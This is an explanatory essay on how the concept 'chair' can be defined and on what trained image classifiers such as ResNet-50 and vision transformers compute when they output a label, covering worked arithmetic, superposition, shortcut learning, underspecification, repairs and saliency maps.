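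Ludwig Wittgenstein's objection in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) also applies to clear cases. He considers the word "game". Board games, ball games and a child throwing a ball at a wall overlap in various ways, as relatives may share a nose or a walk, but he finds no single feature that makes them all games. He also imagines a chair that vanishes when someone goes to fetch it and then reappears. We have no rule for whether to call this a chair, and he thinks we don't miss having one. If he is right, people use the word "chair" competently without a definition, so a program that derives "chair" from one doesn't reproduce what they do.

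In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found experimental support for part of this. People judged some members of a category to be better examples than others, with a chair being a much better example of furniture than a telephone. This is a problem for definitions that sort everything into members and non-members. But Rosch and colleagues also found that chairs share many features, including their general shape and the movements people make when using them. "Chair" may therefore be easier to define than "furniture" or "game", and a definition could sensibly start with sitting.

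The best case for a functional definition comes from a more recent program. Wu, Misra and Chirikjian (2019), in *Is That a Chair?*, define a chair as an object that can stand stably on a flat floor so that a typical person can sit on it, above the ground, with the torso roughly upright. Their program tests objects by simulation, without a list of parts. It drops an object onto a floor from many angles to find its resting positions. For each position, it drops a jointed human figure onto the object 54 times and compares the figure's final posture with a model sitting posture.

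Wu and colleagues needed only 30 example chairs to set up the program. They tested it on 300 computer models of household objects in random orientations, and it was right 97.0% of the time. Two neural networks that judged the same objects from rendered views scored 83.0% and 86.3%. When the objects were upright, as they usually are, the networks did better than the program, scoring 99.3% and 99.0%.

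Two of the test set's "chairs", one with no seat and the other with only two legs, show the appeal of the definition. Both networks labelled both objects as chairs, but the simulation found no position in which anyone could sit on them. Wu and colleagues relabelled the two objects as non-chairs, which counted the result in the simulation's favour. That is reasonable if a chair is something to sit on, but someone who would call the first object "a chair with its seat missing" would have reason to disagree.

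Function also helps a program to generalise. Grabner, Gall and Van Gool (2011), in *What Makes a Chair a Chair?*, fitted an imagined sitter into three-dimensional scenes. After training on a few chairs, their system could also find places to sit on benches and sofas. This is useful for a robot that needs to find a seat, and the robot in *Put the Bear on the Chair!* (2021) used similar reasoning to seat a toy bear on chairs it had not seen before. But generalising by function can also lead a program to label a sofa as a chair.

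Ho (2022), in *A General Framework for the Representation of Function and Affordance*, objects that Stark and Bowyer never found the function that ordinary chairs and the Balans chair share. They wrote a separate definition for each, both in terms of visible features, and joined the two with an "or". Ho's 1987 program had recognised both kinds from one functional definition, although Ho now criticises it for leaving the causal knowledge implicit in its procedures. The simulation of Wu and colleagues also has a single definition and so seems to answer Ho's objection, but it counts a dropped figure as sitting only if both thighs and either the head or chest touch the object. A Balans chair without a backrest would presumably fail this test, even though it fits the definition they give in words.

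Changing the program can handle some hard cases. Both programs treat objects as rigid, but a beanbag takes its shape from the sitter, so it has no fixed surface to test. Simulating soft materials would probably solve this. Whether a doll's chair counts as a chair is a matter of choice. At its real size it is too small for Stark and Bowyer's program, but an option that first rescales objects to the volume of a typical chair should let a well-proportioned one pass. Wu and colleagues give dollhouse chairs as an example of things that look like chairs but don't work as chairs. Their test could not show how the program would treat one, because they had scaled every computer model to the usual size for its class.

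Pictures of chairs are harder to accommodate. Many people would label a photograph of a chair poster "chair", even if there were nothing in the room to sit on. They might do the same for a cartoon chair or a museum chair too fragile to sit on. Whether they are right depends on what the label is for, not on facts about sitting. The builders of an image classifier usually settle the question by collecting pictures that people have already labelled, rather than by writing a definition.

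## What a trained classifier computes when it says "chair"

The best-known collection of labelled pictures comes from the ImageNet competition, and none of its thousand labels is "chair". The official list, ImageNet's *1000 synsets for Task 2*, has barber chair, folding chair, rocking chair and throne. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024), which sorts the labels into groups of similar things, puts only these four under "chair". The list also has park bench, studio couch and toilet seat. An ordinary kitchen chair therefore has no correct label, and a classifier might well label a photograph of one "dining table", which is on the list.

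To get a classifier that returns "chair", one can add a network's outputs for the four chair labels or train a new last layer on pictures labelled "chair". Nearly all the computation is the same either way.

### From pixels to scores

A network consists of units, also called neurons. A unit multiplies each input by a coefficient, adds up the products, and adds another coefficient called the bias. If the total, z, is negative, the unit outputs zero; otherwise it outputs z. This last operation is called ReLU and written max(0, z). Units form layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the outputs of earlier ones.

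ResNet-50 is a standard network that He, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). Its input is 224 × 224 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, so a photograph becomes a list of 150,528 numbers.

The network is convolutional, which means it applies the same small set of coefficients, called a filter, all over the picture. A filter in the first layer has 147 coefficients, one for each colour value in a patch of 7 × 7 pixels. The network applies it at 112 × 112 positions, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge will respond to one anywhere in the picture. The first layer has 64 filters, with only 9,408 coefficients in total, but performs 118 million multiplications.

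Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier layers, so each position depends on a larger part of the photograph. By the end, the grid has shrunk to 7 × 7 positions with 2,048 numbers at each. The network averages each of the 2,048 numbers over all the positions, then computes a score for each label as a weighted sum of those averages. A formula called softmax turns the thousand scores into positive numbers that add up to one, which people usually read as probabilities.

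Vision transformers have much less of this geometry built in. The ones that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues describe in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) cut the picture into squares, typically of 16 × 16 pixels, and convert each square into a list of numbers. They also add one extra list, which belongs to no square and ends up representing the whole picture. Each layer then has two stages:

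- **Attention** mixes information between the lists. The network computes a "query" and a "key" from each list, and one list draws more heavily on another if its query matches the other's key. A square that contains a chair leg can draw on a square at the far side of the photograph.
- **A small network of units** then transforms each list separately. These units use GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU.

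After the last layer, the label scores are weighted sums of the numbers in the extra list.

ResNet-50 has 25.6 million coefficients, according to *Comparison and Benchmarking of AI Models and Frameworks on Mobile Devices* (2020). The three vision transformers that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe range from 86 million (ViT-Base) to 632 million. Some newer models are much bigger, such as the largest version of Meta's DINOv3, which has 7 billion coefficients in 40 layers (*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026)). DINOv3 is self-supervised, meaning that it learned from pictures without human labels (*DINOv3* (2025)). It can still serve as an ImageNet classifier because its developers released it with a final layer that computes the thousand scores (*CanViT* (2026)).

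### A network small enough to compute by hand

Suppose a picture has only four pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The top row is x₁ and x₂, and the bottom row is x₃ and x₄. A network with two units in its middle layer might compute

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = max(0, x₃ − x₄)

score = 2h₁ + h₂ − 0.5

and return "chair" if the score is positive.

The network needs the two max operations. Without them, the three formulas would reduce to a single weighted sum, 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ − x₄ − 2.5, and the middle layer would add nothing. Even a network with fifty layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. With the max operations, a dark top row contributes nothing to the score instead of counting against "chair". The picture (0, 0, 1, 0) gets a score of 0.5, whereas the single weighted sum would give it −1.5.

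For the picture (1, 1, 0.9, 0.2), the full trace is:

1. h₁ = max(0, 1 + 1 − 1) = 1
2. h₂ = max(0, 0.9 − 0.2) = 0.7
3. score = 2 × 1 + 0.7 − 0.5 = 2.2
4. The score is positive, so the label is "chair".

This trace is complete, and anyone who can multiply could check every line. It proves that the network returns "chair" for this picture, so it completely justifies the output. But the picture consists of three light squares and a dark one, and the trace contains no reason to think that they show a chair. The arithmetic would be just as correct if the builder had named the label "teapot".

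We can understand this network much better than the trace alone allows. When x₁ + x₂ is more than 1.25, the first unit adds more than 0.5 to the score, which makes the score positive whatever the bottom row looks like. The dark pixel therefore made no difference to the label. Knowing this would help someone debug the network, but it doesn't support the claim that the picture shows a chair. That would take a further premise, such as "pictures with a bright top row usually show chairs". Any evidence for that premise lies in the training pictures, which are not part of the trace.

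### Recapping the arithmetic

Davis and Lenat discussed this problem long before modern classifiers, in *Explanation* (1980), a draft chapter about TEIRESIAS, which explained MYCIN's conclusions by replaying a record of the rules MYCIN had applied. They thought this was a good way to explain symbolic reasoning if the record had the right level of detail, but doubted that it would work for programs that mainly do arithmetic. For example, they wrote that recapping the arithmetic of a program that calculates the parameters of a complex electrical network would "explain little of the reasoning involved and would teach little physics", because readers would have to interpret each numerical step in symbolic terms themselves.

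An engineer could at least attempt this with the electrical network, because its numbers are voltages, currents and resistances, and a particular multiplication may be an application of Ohm's law. The classifier is harder because there is no comparable law about chairs that h₁ could be an instance of.

Davis and Lenat also use a chess program to illustrate the right level of detail. If the program explains a move by saying that it picked the best choice, the user learns almost nothing. A list of the data transfers inside the processor would be accurate but equally useless. An explanation between these levels, describing how the program searches ahead and evaluates positions, might help. For a classifier, the two useless explanations would be "this label had the highest score" and a list of the multiplications. Nobody wrote a middle level for a trained network, as the programmer did for the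 chess program. One may exist anyway, and researchers who look for circuits inside networks are trying to find it. Davis and Lenat were not optimistic about such cases in general, and doubted that any level of detail would make a diagnosis program based on Bayes' theorem comprehensible to physicians, because its calculations don't resemble the way physicians reason.

Lee (2023), a computer scientist at Berkeley, puts more weight on length in his slides *Deep Neural Networks, Explanations, and Rationality*. He defines an explanation as a short algorithm whose rules people have agreed on, and observes that billions of arithmetic operations are no use to a human. The four-pixel trace is a good test of this definition because it is very short. Everyone also accepts the rules of arithmetic, but nobody has agreed to the rule in the last line, that a positive score means "chair". I think Lee's definition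 correctly excludes the trace, but because of that missing agreement rather than because of length.

Length is also a serious problem for a real network. Kaiming He and colleagues put ResNet-50 at 3.8 billion multiply-adds (one multiplication and one addition each) per picture. *ResRep* (2020) gives 4.09 billion for a widely used version of the network. For the transformers, a picture of 224 × 224 pixels gives 196 squares plus the extra list, and the network uses nearly every coefficient once for each of these 197 lists. Multiplying the number of coefficients by 197 therefore gives a rough estimate of the multiply-adds. The true numbers are somewhat higher, because this ignores the mixing step in attention.

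| Network | Coefficients | Multiplications for one picture | Time at one per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-pixel network | 13 | 10 | 10 seconds |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 3.8 billion | 120 years |
| ViT-Base | 86 million | about 17 billion | about 540 years |
| DINOv3, largest version | 7 billion | about 1.4 trillion | about 44,000 years |

(The first row includes the coefficients of zero that the formulas above leave out, such as the one that links x₃ to h₁.)

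Even a trace that recorded only the output of each unit, as the four-pixel trace does, would be very long. The first layer of ResNet-50 alone would take up 802,816 lines, one for each filter at each position.

### Why one coefficient has no fixed meaning

Like the steps, the coefficients can be hard to interpret. In the four-pixel network, the score includes 2h₁ and 1h₂, but this does not necessarily mean that whatever h₁ detects is twice as important to the score.

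But suppose someone doubles the coefficients and the bias that feed the first unit, and halves the coefficient that leaves it:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2)

score = 1h₁ + h₂ − 0.5

For the picture (1, 1, 0.9, 0.2), h₁ is now 2 instead of 1, and the score is 2 + 0.7 − 0.5, which is still 2.2. The score stays the same for every picture, because doubling the input of a ReLU always doubles its output. The network therefore computes the same function, even though the two units now have equal coefficients in the score. Multiplying by 4 instead of 2 would give h₁ a coefficient of 0.5, half that of h₂. Any positive number works, so infinitely many sets of coefficients describe this classifier.

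Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey many such changes in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. One can swap two units in the same layer along with their coefficients. Adding the same amount to all thousand label scores leaves the softmax results unchanged, so even the score for "rocking chair" is meaningful only relative to the other scores. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) adds examples such as duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing coefficients of both copies, or inserting a unit whose outgoing coefficients are all zero.

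The doubling trick depends on ReLU and fails for the GELU units in a vision transformer. GELU turns an input of 1 into about 0.84 and an input of 2 into about 1.95, more than double. But a transformer's coefficients can be rescaled in another way. Attention depends on the match between queries and keys, which the network calculates by multiplying them, so doubling the coefficients that produce the queries and halving those that produce the keys leaves the network's output unchanged.

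The coefficients can vary even more if the outputs have to stay the same only for a particular set of pictures. In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. They then counted the independent ways to change one layer's coefficients without affecting the outputs for 10,000 training pictures, so long as no unit switched on or off. Once the networks were highly accurate, these made up between 16% and 64% of all independent changes in the second and third layers, so the training pictures only partly determine those layers' coefficients.

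The coefficients still have meaning. Swapping two hidden units is much like renaming a variable from u to v in a symbolic program, which would work just as well afterwards. Doubling and halving the coefficients resembles switching from metres to feet. The product of the coefficients going into and out of h₁ stays the same (1 × 2 and 2 × 1), so a reader who considers them together will not be misled. But a coefficient comes with no unit of measurement, unlike Stark and Bowyer's limit on seat height.

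### Several features in one unit

Rescaling changes how strongly a unit responds, but not which pictures it responds to, so it may be more promising to ask what makes each unit active. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal case in which each unit in an ImageNet classifier responds to one feature of the picture, such as the colour red, a left-facing curve or a dog's snout. Some units in real image classifiers come close to this, including units in the early layers that detect curves. Others are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things.

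Training specifies what the label scores should be, but not what the units between the image and those scores should compute, as Smolensky pointed out in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988). He expected that a network would typically use the activity of many units to represent what a symbolic program represents with one symbol. This is called distributed representation.

Suppose two features of a photograph are "has a seat" and "has wheels", and that a layer has two units, a and b, which can take negative values. A seat adds 1 to both units. Wheels add 1 to a and subtract 1 from b. A stool gives (1, 1), a bicycle wheel gives (1, −1), and an office chair, which has both features, gives (2, 0). Neither unit alone represents seats or wheels, and b is zero for the office chair, as it would be for a blank wall. Both features can still be recovered from the two units together, because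 the amount of seat is (a + b)/2 and the amount of wheels is (a − b)/2.

Networks can also represent more features than they have units, which is called superposition. Add a third feature, "has antlers", and give each feature its own pair of values:

- seat: (1, 0)
- wheels: (−0.5, 0.87)
- antlers: (−0.5, −0.87)

These are three arrows of equal length, pointing as far apart as possible. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arrangement to represent red, green and blue with two numbers. A later layer reads off a feature by multiplying each of the two units by the corresponding value in that feature's pair, adding the results, and replacing a negative total with zero.

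For a stool, the totals are 1 for seat and −0.5 for each of the others, so the later layer correctly detects only a seat. An office chair gives (0.5, 0.87). The totals are about 0.5 for seat, 0.5 for wheels and −1 for antlers, so the layer detects the right two features at half strength. The arrangement fails if all three features appear at once. An office chair under a mounted stag's head gives (0, 0), the same as a blank wall, so no later layer could tell the two apart.

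The arrangement can be useful because such pictures are rare. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through an even smaller case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, with two features and a single unit. Suppose a seat sets the unit to 1, antlers set it to −1, and each feature independently appears in one picture out of a hundred. The unit misrepresents the picture only when both appear, which happens in one picture out of ten thousand. A unit reserved for seats would miss the antlers in one picture out of a hundred. If training rewards the network for representing both features, sharing the unit is much better.

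Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce superposition. They trained very small networks to store five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the networks kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how far this generalises to real networks.

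Polysemantic units in a real classifier are weaker evidence of superposition than they may seem. Shi and colleagues explain that a unit can also respond to two features because the network has mixed them, as in the example of the stool and the bicycle wheel, where each feature has its own direction and there is no crowding. In either case, a reader can't go through the trace and write a word next to each number. The two cases differ in how much work it would take to recover the features and whether the recovered values would be exact.

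Human brains also seem to have shared units. Ivanitskiy and colleagues mention the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", a brain cell that responded to pictures of the actress. It also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

### How the raw trace scores

The trace does very well on two of the five requirements for a readable chain of reasoning. It is perfectly faithful, because it records the computation that produced the label. Its rules are also easy to check, because they are only addition, multiplication and taking the larger of two numbers, and anyone can check one line without understanding the others. The trace of Stark and Bowyer's program does less well on this second requirement, because its rules about backs and arms are open to dispute.

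The four-pixel trace is also short enough for a person to read in full, but ResNet-50's trace is far too long. Reading it faster wouldn't solve the problem, because it has all the shortcomings of the shorter trace.

It is harder to judge whether the steps have stated meanings. Every number in a trace has an exact definition in terms of the pixels, and h₁ can even be described in words as the amount by which the combined brightness of the top row exceeds 1. An exact definition is enough in algebra, where the question is about formulas, but a question about chairs needs steps that refer to seats or legs, or at least to surfaces and edges. For a unit deep inside DINOv3, even the pixel definition would be far too long to write out.

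Readers can verify all the premises needed to establish that the network returns "chair" by comparing the pixel values with the photograph and the coefficients with those in the network's file. To establish that the photograph shows a chair, they would need premises about chairs, and a coefficient is not a statement about anything. They can't check by measurement whether the 2 in front of h₁ is correct, and in the rescaled network the same classifier has a 1 there.

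## What is lost when knowledge is stored in coefficients

In his 1990 essay, Minsky listed several weaknesses of neural networks, including poor short-term memory and trouble with cluttered scenes. He thought the most serious was that nothing outside a network can access the knowledge in its coefficients. He called this the Problem of Opacity.

Minsky expected opacity to hold back learning. Winston's arch program could build on its successes because each example changed one readable condition, such as "the standing blocks must not touch". A network has no such conditions, so it is hard to assign credit for a success or to form a new hypothesis by adjusting an old one. Training does assign credit numerically, by calculating how a slight change in each coefficient would change the error. But this spreads the credit over millions of coefficients, none of which is a claim that anyone could accept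 or reject.

He also thought that networks lose intermediate concepts, such as "seat" and "leg" for a chair. He argued that people usually make sense of a complicated situation by finding a good analogy, and that an analogy needs parts that mean something.

Minsky conceded that symbolic programs can lose concepts too. Suppose a rule requires at least three of a chair's four legs, A, B, C and D, to touch the floor. Written using only "and" and "or", the rule becomes "A and B and C, or A and B and D, or A and C and D, or B and C and D". Each piece is readable, but the idea of counting is gone. Written the same way, "at least five out of ten" becomes 252 groups of five. Minsky's complaint therefore applies to any representation whose elements are too small or too large to mean anything, and coefficients are only one example. He did not want to ban opaque methods, because people often have to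 add up evidence without analysing it.

### Two predictions, 36 years later

Researchers can now use language models to test how inaccessible the coefficients are. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 coefficients of a network that played a video game. The model correctly identified the game as Breakout without running the network or using any tools.

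Image classifiers have been harder to read. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the coefficients of small classifiers, about 125,000 for each. For one trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Claude found that the last layer separates vehicles from animals. When Ahmed renumbered the outputs, Claude still found the two groups but named the classes by their usual order, so it mistook automobiles and trucks for deer and horses. Another classifier sorted satellite pictures with 99.57% accuracy, but Claude described it as recognising animals and labelled the output for trees "frog".

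Ahmed ran most of these tests only once, and a reader with better tools than the model, which had no calculator, might do better. The results still suggest that Minsky's claim needs qualifying. Some of the structure in the coefficients is accessible, but what that structure refers to is much harder to recover. Takehi and colleagues supplied some of that information by stating in their prompt which inputs represented obstacles and targets.

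Minsky also predicted that a network's ability to learn would "eventually slow down" unless it could turn its knowledge into clear representations of new concepts. Networks now have billions of coefficients, and language models have written machine-checked proofs of research-level theorems. Belle and Marcus (2026) argue in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* that purely neural systems remain limited, particularly in structured reasoning. They credit successes in mathematics partly to symbolic components such as Lean, but a network still has to find the proofs that Lean checks.

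These achievements don't strictly refute Minsky, because he qualified his claim with "unless". Some networks do form intermediate concepts, such as the curve detectors in image classifiers, and perhaps this is why they kept improving. He also allowed that the size at which such systems fail might be large enough for our purposes. But the achievements do show that a network can become extremely capable while its knowledge stays unreadable to people. This opacity has mainly been a problem for people who have to check, predict, repair and reuse networks.

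### Right answers for wrong reasons

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes several cases of shortcut learning, in which a classifier gives the right answer for the wrong reasons. One classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. Another recognised wolves by the snow behind them. A third detected pneumonia in chest X-rays by relying on markers that differed between hospitals, some of which had more pneumonia patients than others.

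Ordinary testing tends to miss shortcuts because the test pictures usually come from the same collection as the training pictures. If the horse pictures used for training have copyright tags, the horse pictures used for testing have them too. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes an extreme case, a classifier for horses and zebras that had learned only to detect a watermark. It was 100% accurate on watermarked test pictures and 50% accurate on clean ones, where it called every animal a horse.

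*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) measured a less extreme case. The task was to tell waterbirds from land birds in composite photographs. The background matched the bird 95% of the time, with water behind waterbirds and land behind land birds, and a faint watermark matched the label 90% of the time. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures scored 98.9% on a test set with the same mixture, but 66.5% when both cues pointed to the wrong label.

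Changing one suspicious feature at a time and checking whether the label changes can miss such shortcuts when there are several. Alavi trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in pictures with eight artificial cues, such as a coloured border. Changing one cue rarely changed the label, because the other seven outweighed it. In three of five runs, this test found none of the eight. A test that measured changes in the score found them all.

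It also helps to know what to change. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos et al., 2026) studies cues that people can't see, such as the traces left by a camera model or by JPEG compression. These cues can be informative because people photograph different things in different ways. Pictures captioned as football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. A person could inspect every training photograph without noticing such cues.

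A classifier's trace gives no warning in any of these cases, because the arithmetic is correct either way. The 1991 chair recogniser also accepted objects for bad reasons, but anyone reading its trace could see that it had turned a trash can upside down to make a seat.

### Accuracy does not pick out the reasons

Suppose every training photograph of a chair also shows a table, and no other training photograph does. A classifier that detects seats and one that detects tables will both label these photographs perfectly, but they will disagree about a chair in a field. More photographs from the same source won't help choose between them, and neither will measuring accuracy more carefully.

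This problem is called underspecification. The data do not determine which of the two classifiers will result from training. The two compute different functions, whereas rescaling or swapping units changes the coefficients but not the labels. Alavi argues in causal terms that two accounts of how the pictures came about can fit the training data equally well but disagree on which feature will remain reliable elsewhere.

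Networks trained on the same pictures from different random starting points can disagree in this way, and the disagreements can be useful. In one experiment, Alavi collected pictures that two such networks classified differently, along with pictures on which the classifier had low confidence. A language model then proposed what these pictures had in common. The method identified the right cues to alter, such as the background, in all nine runs without using any labels for the pictures, though it chose from a list of alterations that included the right ones.

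Readable rules can be underspecified too, since two different sets can agree on every example. But a person can compare the rules, notice that one mentions tables, and find a picture that would show which set is right. In Winston's arch lesson, the structures that were not arches served this purpose. Pasting a waterbird onto a forest and keeping the label "waterbird" does the same for a network, provided that someone has thought of the background.

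### Predicting failures

*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld, 2018) proposes that a program is intelligible to the extent that a user can predict how changing its input will change its output. Stark and Bowyer's program does well by this standard because anyone can look up its size limits.

Image classifiers can badly mislabel a picture after a change too faint to see. Weld reproduces an example by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, in which a network labels a photograph "panda", then "gibbon" after they add a carefully chosen pattern. Such altered pictures are called adversarial examples.

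Many tiny changes to an image can add up to a large change in a classifier's score. Suppose the score is just a weighted sum of the 150,528 numbers in ResNet-50's input, with every coefficient equal to 0.1 or −0.1. Increasing each number by 0.001 where the coefficient is positive, and decreasing it by 0.001 where the coefficient is negative, would make no noticeable difference to the image. But each change adds 0.0001 to the score, and together they add about 15. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. A real network is more complicated, but it also adds up many small contributions.

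Classifiers can also fail without an adversary. Stojnić and colleagues recompressed the ImageNet training pictures so that each class tended to have its own JPEG setting, then trained networks on them. Once this link was strong enough to matter, strengthening it made the networks do worse on the original test pictures. The networks improved on test pictures with the same artificial link. Someone who saw only the second result would have chosen the wrong network.

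Rules and networks both have sharp boundaries. Users can find a rule's boundaries in advance, but they usually find a network's by testing it on pictures.

### Repairing one error

Once someone has found a shortcut, they can try to remove it. Alavi retrained the bird classifier on pictures with randomly chosen backgrounds, so that the background no longer helped. Accuracy on birds with both the wrong background and the wrong watermark rose from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on birds with only the wrong watermark fell from 97.3% to 93.5%.

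Alavi's linear model, a simplified version of the classifier, shows why. In this model, a cue that agrees with the label a fraction p of the time has a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)). The background therefore has a weight of ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.9, and the watermark has a weight of 2.2. Suppose the bird has a weight of 2.0. The model adds the weights of cues that point to the correct label and subtracts the weights of those that point to the wrong one. It is right if the total is positive.

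| Picture | Before the repair | After removing the background cue |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong watermark only | 2.0 + 2.9 − 2.2 = 2.7 | 2.0 − 2.2 = −0.2 |
| Wrong background and watermark | 2.0 − 2.9 − 2.2 = −3.1 | 2.0 − 2.2 = −0.2 |

The background had favoured the right answer for a bad reason, which offset the effect of the watermark. Removing the background cue improves the worst total but turns one correct answer into an error. In the real network, randomising both cues raised accuracy to 98.2% even in the worst group.

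Repairs don't always have this effect. Stojnić and colleagues found that making a network less sensitive to JPEG compression also made it less sensitive to other traces, such as those of the camera, possibly because these traces all involve similar fine detail in the pixels. A background and a watermark have little in common. It may be hard to tell before a repair whether two cues are related in this way.

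Another option is to edit the coefficients directly. Ropinski and Kranz (2026), in *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, asked language models to make specific changes to trained classifiers, such as correcting a confusion between two classes. Across 600 runs by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the edited classifiers were 3 to 4 percentage points less accurate overall than the originals. The first edit usually lowered accuracy by more than this, and later edits recovered part of the loss. In 587 of the runs, the language models changed the last layer, which turns features into label scores. They seldom changed the layers that compute the features.

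Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, had much better results with a different kind of fault. They gave vision models faults that can arise when software is moved between systems, such as reversed colour channels. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 123 of 162 broken models and left all 21 intact ones alone. None of its edits lowered a model's score by more than 0.03 points. But each of these faults has a definite inverse that restores a working model, whereas a network that has always recognised birds by their backgrounds has no earlier, correct version to restore.

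Some methods are designed to limit the side effects. According to *X-Edit* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), correcting a medical image classifier by further training can severely damage its existing diagnostic abilities. The paper's method allows only changes to the coefficients that leave the classifier's established representations undisturbed. The slack that Lanzillotta and Hofmann measured helps here, because it lets some coefficients change without affecting the outputs for known pictures. *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* (2025) also reports that changing a network's representation of one class had no effect on the others. So local repairs are possible, but they require special methods and a check on other pictures.

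Explicit rules can also be hard to repair. Minsky observed that adding a rule for each failure works well at first, but each new rule is more likely than the last to interact with the others in unexpected ways. The advantage of rules is that a programmer can trace an unexpected interaction to the rules that caused it.

### Reusing a part

Practitioners now routinely adapt networks trained on ImageNet to other tasks, and a new last layer is often enough. Minsky was too pessimistic in thinking that getting a trained network to do something else would generally require changing its coefficients completely.

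Reusing only the part one wants is harder. A programmer could reuse Stark and Bowyer's stability test for tables, confident that it contains nothing about armrests. A reused network comes with whatever it learned, including its shortcuts. Many pictures in ImageNet's "carton" class have Chinese watermarks, so networks trained on ImageNet can learn to detect them. *Mark My Words* (2023) warns that networks adapted from these may inherit the weakness. It proposes removing the features that respond most strongly to watermarks, and reports that this hardly affects performance.

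Whether a new last layer can avoid a shortcut depends on what the earlier layers compute. Alavi tested this by freezing the earlier layers and retraining only the last one on altered pictures. For the bird classifier, which started from an ImageNet network, accuracy in the worst group reached 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining everything. The network evidently had features for the birds themselves but had not relied on them enough. A cat-and-dog classifier trained from scratch reached only 19.0%, compared with 71.3% after full retraining. It had learned the artificial cues so thoroughly that it had hardly any features for the animals. Both classifiers had scored about 99% on ordinary test pictures, so those scores could not be used to tell which one had reusable features.

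Even a shortcut may be worth keeping for another purpose. Stojnić and colleagues found that some networks are good at telling AI-generated pictures from real ones partly because they are sensitive to traces left by cameras and compression.

### The gain, and whether it requires the losses

In return for these losses, learned classifiers can handle ordinary photographs, which programs with handwritten rules for recognising objects never became good at. Even Ahmed's CIFAR-10 classifiers, which are tiny by current standards, assigned at least 82% of their test photographs to the correct one of ten classes. The 1991 chair recogniser could not have processed any of these photographs, because it needed a geometric model.

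Belle and Marcus, who favour combining networks with symbolic reasoning, accept that experts are unlikely to succeed in writing rules for raw pixels. A black-and-white picture of only 16 × 16 pixels can take 2²⁵⁶ different forms, a number with 78 digits. Minsky gave a related reason in 1990, writing that symbolic programs are inherently poor at problems that involve many weak interactions, as recognising patterns often does. No single pixel is good evidence of a chair, but a network can combine thousands of slight indications, and this makes its reasons hard to state.

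Some accurate models are still readable. Weld describes a model that Rich Caruana and colleagues built to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It adds up contributions from individual features, such as age, and from some pairs of features. A doctor can look at the curve for each individual feature. On problems with a moderate number of meaningful features, models of this type are about as accurate as neural networks.

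One of the curves indicated that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, probably because patients with asthma received prompt, aggressive treatment. The model was very accurate on test data, but it could have badly underestimated the danger to an untreated patient with asthma. Being readable did not stop the model from learning this shortcut, but it meant a doctor could see the shortcut and remove it by setting the asthma term to zero.

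In a widely cited 2019 article, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards. She argued that when data have meaningful features, simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones. Being able to read a model can even improve accuracy, since it helps people find mistakes in their data.

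Critics reply that her strongest cases involve tabular data, such as medical or criminal records. Each column in such a table already has a meaning, because someone recorded the patient's age or asked about asthma, whereas individual pixels have no such meaning. A model like the one for pneumonia, applied to the input of ResNet-50, would have 150,528 curves, one for each colour value in the image, and more than 11 billion possible pairs of inputs. A person could inspect any one of the curves but would learn nothing from it about what a chair looks like.

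This reply is right about the evidence from tables, but it leaves open whether a network could turn pixels into meaningful features and pass them to a readable model. Rudin thought something like this was possible. Her examples included a classifier that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of birds in its training images.

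## Finding the steps inside a trained network

Some units in a trained image classifier respond to things like wheels or seats, even though nobody trained the network to detect them. If people could also follow how these units affect one another, they might find a readable chain of steps already inside the classifier. Some researchers look for evidence of such steps in the pixels that influenced a label, and others trace the parts of the network that produced the label.

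### Maps of influential pixels

A heatmap, or saliency map, colours each pixel of a photograph by its influence on the score for a label. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is how fast the score rises as a pixel gets slightly brighter. For the four-pixel network and the picture (1, 1, 0.9, 0.2), both middle units are active, so the score is 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + (x₃ − x₄) − 0.5. The gradients are 2, 2, 1 and −1.

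Gradients describe only the effects of tiny changes. Another common method, integrated gradients, brightens the picture gradually from all black. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the pixel's final brightness. In this example, the first unit stays off until the picture reaches half its final brightness, so each top pixel gets 1 instead of 2. The bottom pixels get 0.9 and −0.2. The four numbers add up to 2.7, the difference between the picture's score (2.2) and that of an all-black one (−0.5).

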